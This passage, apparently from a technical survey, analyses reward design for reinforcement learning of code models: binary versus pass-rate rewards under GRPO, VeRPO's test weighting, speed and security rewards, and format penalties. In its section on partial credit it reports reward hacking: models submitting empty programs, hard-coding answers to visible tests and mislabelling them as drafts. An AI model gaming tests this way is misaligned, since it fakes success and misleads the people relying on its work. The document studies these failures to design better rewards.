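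*Magistral* reports a similar result for a larger model. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with the binary reward and again with the share of tests passed. Mistral discards groups whose rewards are all equal, and the denser reward produced fewer of them, so training was faster and discarded a third as much data. But the final score on LiveCodeBench was 2% lower, and Mistral kept the binary reward. Mistral did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO's stretching of small reward differences cannot explain the lower score.

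Answer length also grew more slowly with the pass-rate reward. This may matter because the same paper found that reward rises roughly with the logarithm of output length. If a simple program can get much of the reward, the model has less incentive to work through a hard problem at length. But the slower growth could also be a side effect of weaker learning, and Mistral's single comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Mistral suspects that partial rewards give a false signal to incorrect solutions and vary with minor differences between implementations.

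Su and colleagues got the opposite result. Their model scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench with the pass-rate reward and 59.2 with the binary one. The length of training is a more likely explanation than the negative reward they gave failed programs in the binary run, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 with GRPO's advantages. They compared the two rewards after 100 steps, about an eighth of the length of the Nanjing runs, in which the pass-rate reward also led at first. Nobody has continued their comparison long enough to see whether the pass-rate reward's lead would fade too.

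The pass-rate run's higher average reward and lower variance, which Su and colleagues also cite as advantages, are not evidence of better learning. A program's pass rate is never lower than its binary reward, so identical programs get a higher average reward when scored by pass rate. GRPO rescales the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 in every group whose rewards differ, so lower variance in the raw rewards does not in itself make the updates steadier.

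### Why the additional signal leads nowhere

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass-rate reward is practically binary because programs tend to pass either all the tests for a problem or none. Among the groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% had three or more different rewards, and 47.2% of the individual rewards were strictly between 0 and 1.

They then examined the direction of the updates. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and selected 392 problems on which none of its 16 rollouts was a full solution. For each problem, they had DeepSeek-R1 write a reference program that passed every test. They computed the GRPO update for the group, applied it with a very small step size, and measured how the log-probability of the reference program $y^*$ changed:

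$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^*) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y^*).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y^*)$ is the probability that the model writes the reference program, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the step. $\Delta$ should be positive if the update moves the model towards correct programs, but its values clustered tightly around zero. With a binary reward, $\Delta$ would have been exactly zero in these groups, so pass rates helped very little on problems without a full solution, where they are supposed to help most.

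When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the reference program to the group and gave it a reward of 1, $\Delta$ became noticeably positive under both rewards. This comparison is somewhat biased against the failed programs, since the added program was a paraphrase of the one whose probability they were measuring. The test also tracks only one reference program per problem, so an update could make a different correct program more likely without changing $\Delta$ much.

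A short calculation shows what a positive $\Delta$ requires. For a small step size $\eta$,

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*),$$

where $g_i$ measures how much the reference program gains when rollout $y_i$ becomes more likely. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the sum equals $N$ times the covariance between $A_i$ and $g_i$. The update therefore helps only if the programs that pass more tests than average are also the ones that pull the model towards the reference. If pass rate and $g_i$ are unrelated, the contributions tend to cancel, however many different rewards the group contains.

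Li and colleagues observed this cancellation by applying the update from one rollout at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some updates raised the probability of the reference program and others lowered it.

To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program for the 392 problems with the reference and classify the error. They called a program helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They called it harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or on features of the tests, or was too slow. Of the 318 problems with both kinds of program, 116 (36.5%) had a harmful program that passed more tests than the best helpful one. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage, so the optimizer makes the harmful program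 more likely and the helpful one less likely.

The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. With the same instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found such a conflict on only 23.0% of the problems. The original instructions also told the judge each program's pass rate, and when Li and colleagues removed that information, DeepSeek-R1's figure fell to 41.9%. Across all the judges and instructions they tried, the figure ranged from 21.5% to about 57%, which puts the main result at the top of the range. The 36.5% figure varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%.

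Both figures are also consistent with pass rates ranking programs correctly more often than not. On nearly two thirds of the problems with both kinds of program, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one. A single misranked pair among 16 programs counts as a conflict, so even a fairly good measure of progress would produce some conflicts. The classification also favors programs that resemble the reference, so it may count a sound alternative algorithm as harmful even when fixing one line would make it a full solution.

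### A brute-force program that passes 84% of the tests

In one of the Nanjing problems, the program receives a grid of integers and must output a second grid, in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the first, modulo 12345. One rollout multiplied all the entries into one huge integer and divided it by each entry in turn. It passed 84% of the tests and ran out of time on the others. Another rollout passed fewer tests because of a logical error, but Li and colleagues considered it closer to a correct solution.

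No small change would fix the brute-force program. Reducing the product modulo 12345 at each step would keep the numbers small, but division would then fail for some entries, because 12345 is divisible by 3 and 5. A fast solution avoids division by multiplying, for each entry, the product of all entries before it by the product of all entries after it.

An invented group of eight programs shows how training would treat such programs. Two use brute force and pass 84% of the tests. Two are nearly correct but pass only 20%, because their error affects most inputs. The other four pass 40%. No program solves the problem, so the binary reward doesn't change the model. The pass-rate reward produces the advantages in the second column. The last two columns show what happens if one of the nearly correct programs is written without the error and passes every test.

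| Program | Pass rate, no full solution | Pass rate, one full solution | Binary, one full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | none in the group | +1.63 | +2.65 |
| Brute force, 84% (two programs) | +1.62 | +1.04 | −0.38 |
| Other failures, 40% (four programs) | −0.26 | −0.59 | −0.38 |
| Nearly correct, 20% (two programs, then one) | −1.11 | −1.33 | −0.38 |

Until an attempt solves the whole problem, the pass-rate reward strengthens brute force and suppresses the approach that would lead to a full solution, so the next group of attempts is less likely to contain one.

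Rewarding the share of tests passed still causes trouble after a full solution appears. The two brute-force programs receive a combined advantage of +2.08, more than the full solution's +1.63. The remaining nearly correct program gets the lowest advantage in the group. It probably shares most of its text with the full solution, so the two updates partly cancel. Under the binary reward, the full solution gets +2.65 and every failure gets a mild −0.38.

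If the nearly correct programs passed 95% of the tests, the pass-rate reward would favor them over brute force, as its supporters intend. Brute force scores well when a test suite has many small inputs and a few large ones, but it would score poorly if most of the inputs were large.

### Average reward can favor a model that solves nothing

The same problem appears in the expected reward, which is the quantity that training maximizes. For example, one model might always write the brute-force program for the grid problem, so it passes 84% of the tests every time but never solves the problem. Another might write a full solution half the time and a program that fails every test the other half.

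| | Average pass-rate reward | Average binary reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambitious model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | over 0.99 |

The pass-rate reward gives the safe model 0.84 and the ambitious model 0.50, so an optimizer that turned the ambitious model into the safe one would be correctly maximizing the reward. The training curve would rise from 0.50 to 0.84 while the share of solved attempts fell from half to none. The curve would no longer estimate pass@1, so anyone who uses a pass-rate reward should record the share of full solutions separately.

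More generally, let the safe program pass a share $a$ of the tests. Let the ambitious approach succeed with probability $p$ and pass a share $f$ of the tests when it fails. The ambitious approach earns more on average if $p + (1-p)f > a$, or

$$p > \frac{a - f}{1 - f}.$$

With $a = 0.84$ and $f = 0$, the model has to succeed more than 84% of the time before the attempt is worthwhile. If failed attempts pass 60% of the tests, the threshold falls to 60%. If they pass 84% or more, any chance of success is enough. Rewarding the pass rate therefore discourages the correct approach most when its failed attempts pass few tests. Under the binary reward, the threshold is always zero.

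A model that solves the problem every time earns 1 under either reward. The two rewards differ in how they rank models that can't yet do this, as is the case for most of training. The argument is also consistent with the larger deficits at pass@16 in the Nanjing results, because a model that mostly writes safe programs loses the occasional successes that pass@16 counts. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

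### Repairing existing software

The threshold is especially high when the code passes most of its tests before the model edits it. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to resolve reported issues in Python repositories. In this kind of task, most tests check that existing features still work, and only a few check the requested change.

One issue required a change in aiohttp, a Python library for web communication. The original code passed 65 of 66 tests, so leaving it unchanged would have earned a pass-rate reward of 0.985. The model added the necessary check but did not import something it used, and the number of passed tests fell to 63. It then added the import and passed all 66. If an attempt can end only with a full repair or with the missing import, then by the formula above it must succeed more than (65 − 63)/(66 − 63), or two thirds,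 of the time to earn more on average than doing nothing. A binary reward gives nothing for unchanged code, so an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward.

Xu and colleagues measured this imbalance over many patches. Under the pass-rate reward, the average loss for breaking existing behavior was 3.71 times the average gain for making progress. In the run that used this reward, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

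The run collapsed early. Its last score is from step 50, and Xu and colleagues stopped any run whose score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps. With the binary reward, the same model improved from 26.0% to 34.6% over 200 steps on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They trained each version only once, and a single run can collapse for other reasons. But the failure is much larger than the two-point gaps on contest problems, and the measured preference for doing nothing offers a clear explanation.

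Repeated tests also distort the pass rate. An issue in pandas, a data analysis library, required deprecation warnings for three classes, a cleaned-up module namespace, and a function that still worked as before. Three tests covered the warnings, one for each class, and the other two requirements had one test each. Four more tests passed whatever the model did. One patch added the warnings but left the namespace wrong and broke the function, and it passed 7 of the 9 tests. Another got the namespace and the function right but not the warnings, and it passed 6. The pass-rate reward is therefore higher for the patch that met one requirement than for the patch that met two, because the warnings had three tests. Xu and colleagues' weighted reward is higher for the second patch.

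### Systems that use pass rates anyway

Su and colleagues chose pass rates for the code stage of Klear-Reasoner based on their own comparison. The choice has less direct support in other systems, four of which Li and colleagues list. PRIME, which trains a model to score intermediate steps, uses the pass rate to measure the final outcome on code. CURE trains one model to write both programs and unit tests and uses pass rates to judge improvements in both. Xiaomi's MiMo gives harder tests more weight to make the reward less sparse, and DELTA uses pass rates only as a warm-up before a binary reward. The PRIME and CURE experiments do not separate the effect of the pass rate from that of the other components, so they do not show whether a binary reward would have worked as well.

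### Where the comparison may not apply

The evidence against plain pass rates comes mostly from Python contest problems and from models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently. Binary rewards also don't always work well outside contests. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), a code-repair model got worse while training on a binary reward, and the share of its repairs that compiled fell from 87.75% to 84.25%. Training was stable with a reward that had an intermediate level for code that ran but was incomplete.

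Li and colleagues also used the same settings for both rewards and did not tune them for either. This makes the rewards easier to compare, but a learning rate chosen for pass rates might have improved the pass-rate runs.

None of these comparisons used a learned value function, as PPO does. PPO's baseline does not depend on the rewards of the other responses in the group, which could reduce the conflicts within groups. But a value function would not remove the preference for the safe model, because any algorithm that maximizes the expected reward has that preference.

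The models in these experiments could already solve many of their training problems, so the binary reward had successes to reinforce. A model that almost never succeeds may be able to learn only from partial credit, which can work very well, as it did on Clay and colleagues' AIME problem. But that credit rewarded intermediate steps toward the answer, whereas a model that has learned to multiply the whole grid into one integer has to abandon that method before it can pass the last 16% of the tests.

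## Choosing a corrected form of partial credit

The plain pass rate is only one way to give partial credit. A designer can also reward stages of execution, restrict partial credit to the start of training, or give harder tests more weight.

### Rewarding programs for running

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) used four reward levels in *CodeRL*, an early system that trained a code model on test results. A program got −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed every test.

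*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses a finer scale because of how programs fail on problems that require exact output. In its benchmark runs, about 60% of the failures printed the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing, in some cases after reading the input and computing a value. A binary reward scores such a program the same as one with a syntax error, even if adding a single print statement would fix it.

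The table shows both scales, with CodeRL's stretched to run from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | CodeRL, rescaled | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile or parse | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Prints output but passes no test | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Passes *k* of *T* tests, but not all | 0.35 | 0.6 + 0.4*k*/*T* |
| Passes every test | 1 | 1 |

The two scales differ most in their reward for a program that runs but gets everything wrong. A program that ignores its input and prints 0 earns at least 0.35 on CodeRL's scale and at least 0.6 on SecureCodeRL's. By the threshold formula for safe and ambitious programs, $p > (a-f)/(1-f)$, a real attempt that either solves the problem or crashes earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 19% of the time under CodeRL's scale, or 50% under SecureCodeRL's. If a model needs partial credit because it rarely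 succeeds, its success rate is far below both thresholds.

Sijwali and Saha's results are too few to show whether their scale works. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with PPO and tested each version on 20 prompts. Their best version wrote valid Python for 12 prompts, compared with 9 before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one prompt. Two other PPO versions wrote valid Python for only 3 and 5 prompts. Sijwali and Saha left a comparison with a binary reward to future work.

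The reported average rewards also do not match the scale. The total reward is 0.6 times the staged score plus 0.4 times a security score, and the security score was 1 for every program in the test. For the model with 9 of 20 programs that parse, the average must be at least 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 ≈ 0.45, but the reported average is 0.40. A functional score based only on tests passed would fit the reported figure better.

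Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, found that models exploited this kind of credit when trained to program in languages with little training data, such as Fortran and OCaml. When they rewarded programs that ran without errors but gave the wrong output, models were very likely to learn to exploit the reward, for example by submitting empty programs. When they rewarded programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem statement, models hard-coded the answers to those tests and called the result a draft.

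With GRPO, a smaller bonus would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose only one of the 32 programs in a group runs, and none solves the problem. The program that runs gets an advantage of $\sqrt{31} \approx +5.6$ whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The size of the bonus matters only when the group also contains a full solution.

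Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues kept the binary reward and improved the training prompt instead. For Fortran and OCaml, they collected faulty programs from an untrained model, asked OpenAI's o3 for advice on the mistakes, and added that advice to the prompt. They report that Qwen3-4B solved the Fortran training problems on only 0.09% of attempts before training. At that rate, about 2.8% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a success if every problem were equally hard.

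The reward stayed at zero for the first several steps, but then the model started to learn. It succeeded on 6.64% of attempts over the whole run, and its score on separate Fortran problems rose from 0% to 15%, even though the test prompt left out the advice. The approach did not improve two smaller models on the same set of problems. Still, when a model seems to need partial credit, a prompt that prevents its most common mistakes may be enough.

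### Switching to a binary reward after a warm-up

Another option is to use partial credit until the model starts to find full solutions and then remove it. Li and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, with the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 of 768 steps and a binary reward for the rest.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary throughout | 40.6 | 57.6 |
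| Pass rate throughout | 40.9 | 55.6 |
| Pass rate, then binary | 40.6 | 57.8 |

The warm-up did not improve on the binary reward. It may have avoided the lower pass@16 score of the run that used the pass rate throughout, but a two-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

By contrast, results on DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming problems, suggest that a warm-up with dense rewards can help. DELTA includes families of problems that a model fails to solve even in many attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can still succeed on such problems. After a long period with almost no reward, accuracy rises abruptly to nearly 100%. The paper explores several techniques for achieving this, including the dense-reward warm-up, replaying earlier experience, ordering the problems in a curriculum, and adding verification to the training loop, so the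 warm-up may not account for all of the improvement.

The two findings are compatible if a warm-up helps only when the model has no successes to learn from. DeepSeek's model had plenty, since it solved more than three quarters of the training problems at least once with the binary reward. There are none at first on the unsolved families in DELTA, so even weak guidance toward correct solutions could be valuable. It would only have to raise the success rate to about 1%, at which point 15% of groups of 16 become informative and training can switch to the binary reward.

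This does not explain why partial credit helped so little on the 774 contest problems that neither the binary run nor the pass-rate run solved. A likely reason is that contest problems often need quite different algorithms, while problems in a synthetic family are similar enough that a method learned on one carries over to the rest.

The length of the warm-up could matter too. If accuracy can stay near zero for a long time before it rises, 256 steps may be too few for the hardest problems. Li and colleagues report results for only this switching point. A more direct test would be to train a model only on problems it never solves, with and without the warm-up.

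### Giving harder tests more weight

A pass rate counts every test equally, so a program can score well on the easy ones alone. Xiaomi's MiMo tries to correct this by grouping tests by difficulty and treating the groups like subtasks, each worth part of the score. Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea with the reward

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 or 0 as before and $w_k$ is larger for harder tests. To estimate difficulty, they had three models attempt each problem and measured how often the programs passed each test. They then labeled roughly the hardest third of the tests for each problem as hard, the next third as medium and the rest as easy.

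DeepSeek's model scored 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16 with these weights, slightly below its results with the plain pass rate. This is not a full test of MiMo's reward, because Xiaomi has not published some key details and Li and colleagues call their version an approximation.

The labeling method may also have weakened the effect. Suppose 90 of a problem's 100 tests are easy and differ only slightly in how often programs pass them. About 33 tests still get the "hard" label, so about 23 easy tests receive the same weight as the 10 hard ones.

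In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed VeRPO, a method that directly accounts for the number of easy tests. They measured how often Qwen3-8B's programs passed each test in TACO, a collection of programming problems, and counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. Easy tests then dominate the reward because there are so many of them, even if each has a small weight, a problem Wang and colleagues call cardinality bias.

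A short calculation shows how the bias works. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of programs in the group that pass test $k$. If the reward is the weighted sum of passed tests and the trainer subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage of program $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,(s_{ik} - \rho_k).$$

For example, a problem might have ten tests, each with weight 0.1, where $\rho_k$ is 0.9 on nine easy tests and 0.1 on the hard one. Passing the hard test adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 to the advantage, and failing an easy test subtracts 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. One failed easy test therefore cancels the gain from passing the hard test. A program that uses a new approach and fails several easy tests gets a negative advantage, even if it passes the hard one.

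VeRPO changes the weights in two ways. It gives a test more weight if few programs pass it, and it divides that weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_k}}{\hat N(\rho_k) + \delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_k) = \sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_k - \rho_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2. The tiny constant $\delta$ keeps the division stable. $\hat N$ is a smooth count of tests with similar pass rates, so a test with the same pass rate adds 1 and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The parameter $\sigma$ controls how close two pass rates must be to count as similar. In the paper's worked examples, it is half the standard deviation of the tests' pass rates.

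For the suite of ten tests, $\sigma$ is 0.12. Each easy test has a numerator of $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.165$ and a denominator of $\hat N = 9$, so its weight is 0.018. The hard test has a numerator of $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.819$ and a denominator of $\hat N = 1$, so its weight stays at 0.819. The nine easy tests now have a combined weight of 0.165, about a fifth of the hard test's weight.

In one possible group of ten programs with these pass rates, eight programs pass all nine easy tests and fail the hard one. Another passes the hard test and three easy tests, and the last passes the other six easy tests. The table gives the advantages under three sets of weights. The middle column uses VeRPO's difficulty factor without dividing by $\hat N$.

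| Tests passed | Equal weights | Difficulty weights only | VeRPO weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine easy (eight programs) | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Hard and three easy | −0.42 | −0.11 | +0.64 |
| Six easy | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.12 |

Weighting tests only by difficulty still gives a negative advantage to the only program that passes the hard test. Dividing each test's weight by the number of similar tests makes that program the only one with a positive advantage.

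Whether that is an improvement depends on why the program passed. It might contain the key idea along with a careless error. But a program that always prints −1 would get the same result if the hard test and three of the easy ones happen to expect −1. VeRPO weights tests by how rarely programs pass them, not by whether passing them shows that an approach can lead to a full solution. In the grid problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests. If other programs failed some of the tests it passed, VeRPO would count those tests as hard and give the brute-force program the additional credit.

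The division helps with repeated tests, which tend to have the same pass rate. In the pandas issue, it would stop the three tests for nearly identical warnings from counting three times. But it also treats unrelated tests as copies if they are equally hard, so ten tests of ten different features, all with a pass rate of 0.2, together count about as much as one test.

### How much VeRPO's weights contribute

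VeRPO combines the weighted test score with a separate reward for solving the whole problem by computing an advantage for each and adding the two. The separate reward is $0.95^n$ for a full solution on attempt $n$, so solving the problem in fewer attempts earns slightly more, and 0 if the model never solves it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, both with a single attempt and with up to four, where the model saw the test results and could revise its program.

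With a single attempt, VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward by an average of 1.26 points across the test sets. With up to four attempts, the average gain was 3.12 points, and the gain on Codeforces contest problems was 8.83. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also improved on every benchmark reported. The single-attempt setting is the closest to Li and colleagues' experiments, and the gain there was small, so the two sets of results contradict each other less than they appear to.

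Wang and colleagues also trained versions of VeRPO with parts removed. The table shows pass@1 with up to four attempts on two benchmarks, and the mean across all five benchmarks in this comparison.

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary | 31.6 | 30.5 | 51.5 |
| Plain pass rate only | 29.4 | 29.6 | 50.7 |
| Difficulty weights only | 35.2 | 30.3 | 51.7 |
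| VeRPO weights only | 37.6 | 31.1 | 53.7 |
| VeRPO's full-solution reward only | 34.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |
| Complete VeRPO | 40.4 | 33.1 | 55.0 |

About 3 of the 8.8 points gained on Codeforces do not come from partial credit. VeRPO scored 34.7 with its full-solution reward alone, compared with 31.6 for GRPO. That reward gives slightly less for later solutions and is not divided by the group's standard deviation, and either change could explain the difference. Adding the weighted test score raised the result by another 5.8 points.

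Simpler forms of partial credit added much less. When Wang and colleagues combined the full-solution reward with either the plain pass rate or the difficulty weights, Codeforces scores were 35.1 to 35.8, about 0.4 to 1.1 points above the full-solution reward alone. Averaged over the five benchmarks, both combinations scored within 0.6 points of the full-solution reward alone. VeRPO's correction for the number of similar tests therefore seems to account for most of the benefit, although Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

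Difficulty weighting did better in Wang and colleagues' results than their summary suggests. They write that the plain pass rate and the difficulty weights, each used alone, both did worse than GRPO, especially on harder benchmarks, including Codeforces. But difficulty weights alone beat GRPO on Codeforces by 3.6 points. They trailed GRPO by 0.2 to 1.8 points on three other benchmarks, and their mean score was almost the same as GRPO's.

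VeRPO's advantage doesn't come from its denser signal alone. In the runs with several attempts, 60% to 70% of GRPO's groups were uninformative, compared with less than 25% of VeRPO's for most of training. The plain pass rate also left far fewer uninformative groups, yet it gave the worst result in the table. Replacing test results with a learned reward model was even riskier, and training collapsed after about 190 steps.

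### Why partial final results fall outside the shaping guarantee

Reinforcement learning has a well-known theorem about bonuses that guide a model without changing which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved it in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

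$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts future rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate terms cancel over a whole attempt:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of the final state is always zero, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so the bonus cannot change how policies rank overall. It can still speed up learning by giving the model earlier feedback on which steps led to promising states.

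Suppose a model revises a program over several turns, and the potential is the share of tests that the current version passes. If the first version passes 40% and the second 84%, the bonuses are +0.40 and +0.44. If the model then stops, the potential drops to zero and the model loses 0.84, so the bonuses sum to zero. A model that goes from 20% to 100% gets +0.20, +0.80 and −1.00, which also sum to zero, so its total reward is the ordinary 1 for solving the problem.

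A reward for a partial final result leaves out the last deduction, so a model that stops at 84% keeps 0.84. The total then depends on how the attempt ended, and the theorem no longer applies. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus without the required form, there is some task in which it changes the best behavior. This does not mean that every such bonus does harm, but some can, since rewarding the pass rate can favor safe programs.

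Potential-based shaping can help only if each turn gets its own advantage. When the model gives a single answer and the trainer treats it as one action, there are no intermediate states to reward. The only bonus the theorem allows is then the same for every rollout in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The bonuses also cancel over several turns if the trainer sums them and computes one advantage per rollout, as GRPO does.

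VeRPO computes an advantage for each turn, but it gives credit for the tests that each version passes and never subtracts that credit later. The support for it comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

### Making secondary rewards depend on correctness

Designers often want programs to be fast or secure as well as correct. A reward for speed or security can cause the same trouble as partial credit if incorrect programs can earn it. A simple rule would be to give this reward only to correct programs.

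In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining correctness with speed. They compared each program's running time with those of human solutions to the same problem. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after 10,000 steps. The last two columns count only correct programs that ranked among the fastest 50% or 30% of human solutions.

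| Reward | Correct | Correct, fastest 50% | Correct, fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Full reward only if correct and fast | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |
| Some reward if correct, more if also fast | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| Separate rewards for correctness and speed, added | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 |
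| Speed only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards that required correctness made programs faster while keeping the share of correct ones about the same. Adding separate rewards for correctness and speed lowered that share by 11 points, because fast but wrong programs still earned some reward. When only speed was rewarded, the model stopped producing correct programs, which is unsurprising because a program can finish quickly by doing nothing useful. Chambon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured speed with time limits on selected tests. The difference between requiring correctness and adding the rewards is large enough to be convincing, but they ran this comparison on only one model.

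Requiring correctness is not enough if speed is measured poorly. In an earlier experiment, Chambon and colleagues rewarded only correct programs for speed, basing the reward directly on average running time. The share of correct programs fell from 46.9% to 43.1%, and the share that were both correct and in the fastest half rose only from 20.6% to 21.7%.

Simple thresholds worked better than finely graded rewards. With a continuous reward from 0 to 1 for correct programs and −1 for wrong ones, 24.3% of programs were correct and in the fastest half, compared with 29.8% with a threshold. Chambon and colleagues suggest that thresholds filter out some of the noise in the timings.

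Narrowing the reward range for correct programs to between 0.5 and 1 lowered the figure to 21.4%, close to the result for correctness alone. Training did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the smaller reward difference between fast and slow programs also weakened the incentive for speed.

One of the two successful rewards treats correct but slow programs the same as wrong ones, while the other ranks them between wrong programs and fast, correct ones. This choice made little difference to correctness on the 7-billion-parameter model but mattered more on Qwen2.5-32B. With the stricter reward, Qwen2.5-32B produced correct programs 55.7% of the time and correct programs in the fastest half 39.6% of the time. With a version that included an intermediate level, the figures were 59.6% and 36.3%. The intermediate level is therefore the better choice only if slow solutions are still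 useful.

SecureCodeRL's reward breaks the rule by adding the security score whether or not the program works. Sijwali and Saha's security scanner found no problems in any of the test outputs, including those that were not valid Python. An output that does not parse can therefore earn 0.4 out of 1. A program that only prints 0 earns at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from the staged score and another 0.4 for security, for a total of at least 0.76. If only programs that pass every test could earn the security credit, the output that does not parse would earn 0 and the program that prints 0 would earn at least 0.36.

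## Setting the penalty for malformed output

Most designers want malformed output to earn a lower reward, because software cannot use an answer it cannot find. They can give a bonus for correct formatting, subtract a penalty for a format violation, or use a gate, which gives malformed output the lowest reward without grading it. With GRPO, the effect on training often depends more on the other answers in the group than on the value the rule assigns.

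### Bonus, penalty and gate

*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds a bonus of up to 1 for correct formatting to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a term for how accurately the model states its confidence. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, also give up to 1 each for accuracy and format. They cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of training with one tagged format and a fixed set of format rewards.

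In *Magistral*, a response that breaks any format condition gets a reward of 0. One condition is that the response must begin with the opening reasoning tag, so a correct boxed answer still gets 0 if the model writes a greeting first.

The table compares these rules but omits the terms for confidence, length and language. "Gate at −1" adds a harsher gate to a plain 1/0 reward.

| Outcome | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 0.2 | Penalty of 0.2 | *Magistral*'s gate | Gate at −1 |
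|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well-formed | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, malformed | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, well-formed | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards under the 0.2 bonus and the 0.2 penalty differ by the same amount in every row. Subtracting the group mean removes this constant, so both rules give the same advantages in GRPO and RLOO. When a prompt imposes no format, Lu and colleagues give every answer a format reward of 1, which cancels in the same way. The format rule affects the advantages only through how much reward a malformed answer loses and whether it can still earn credit for being correct.

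The second row applies only if the checker can find the answer. A response that boxes 117 but omits a reasoning tag is correct but malformed. If 117 is unboxed, the checker can't find it, so the response gets the reward in the bottom row under every rule. A violation that keeps the checker from finding the answer therefore works like a gate, even if the designer didn't intend one.

For the same reason, a plain 1/0 reward already discourages a missing box, since the unboxed 117 earns 0 and the boxed 117 earns 1. An additional penalty only makes the unboxed answer score lower than a wrong answer in a box.

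### Correct answers in the wrong format

Suppose a group of eight contains seven well-formed wrong answers and one response that boxes 117 but omits a tag. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Rule | Correct, malformed | Wrong, well-formed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus or penalty of 0.2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| *Magistral*'s gate or a gate at −1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

The model learns to repeat the only correct solution with the small bonus or penalty, but learns to avoid it with a gate. With the bonus of 1, all eight rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing.

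More generally, let $d$ be the penalty, so the correct but malformed answer gets $1-d$ and the wrong answers get 0. For any $d$ between 0 and 1, the correct answer scores higher and its advantage is +2.65. At $d = 1$ the rewards are equal, and above 1 the advantage is −2.65. A designer who cares more about correctness than format should therefore keep the penalty below the reward for a correct answer.

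Within that range, the size of the penalty matters if the group also contains a well-formed correct answer. In a group with one well-formed correct answer, one malformed correct answer and six well-formed wrong ones, a penalty of 0.2 gives the two correct answers advantages of +1.97 and +1.46, so training reinforces both and slightly prefers the well-formed one. With a penalty of 0.9, they get +2.63 and −0.11. *Magistral*'s gate would give them +2.63 and −0.66.

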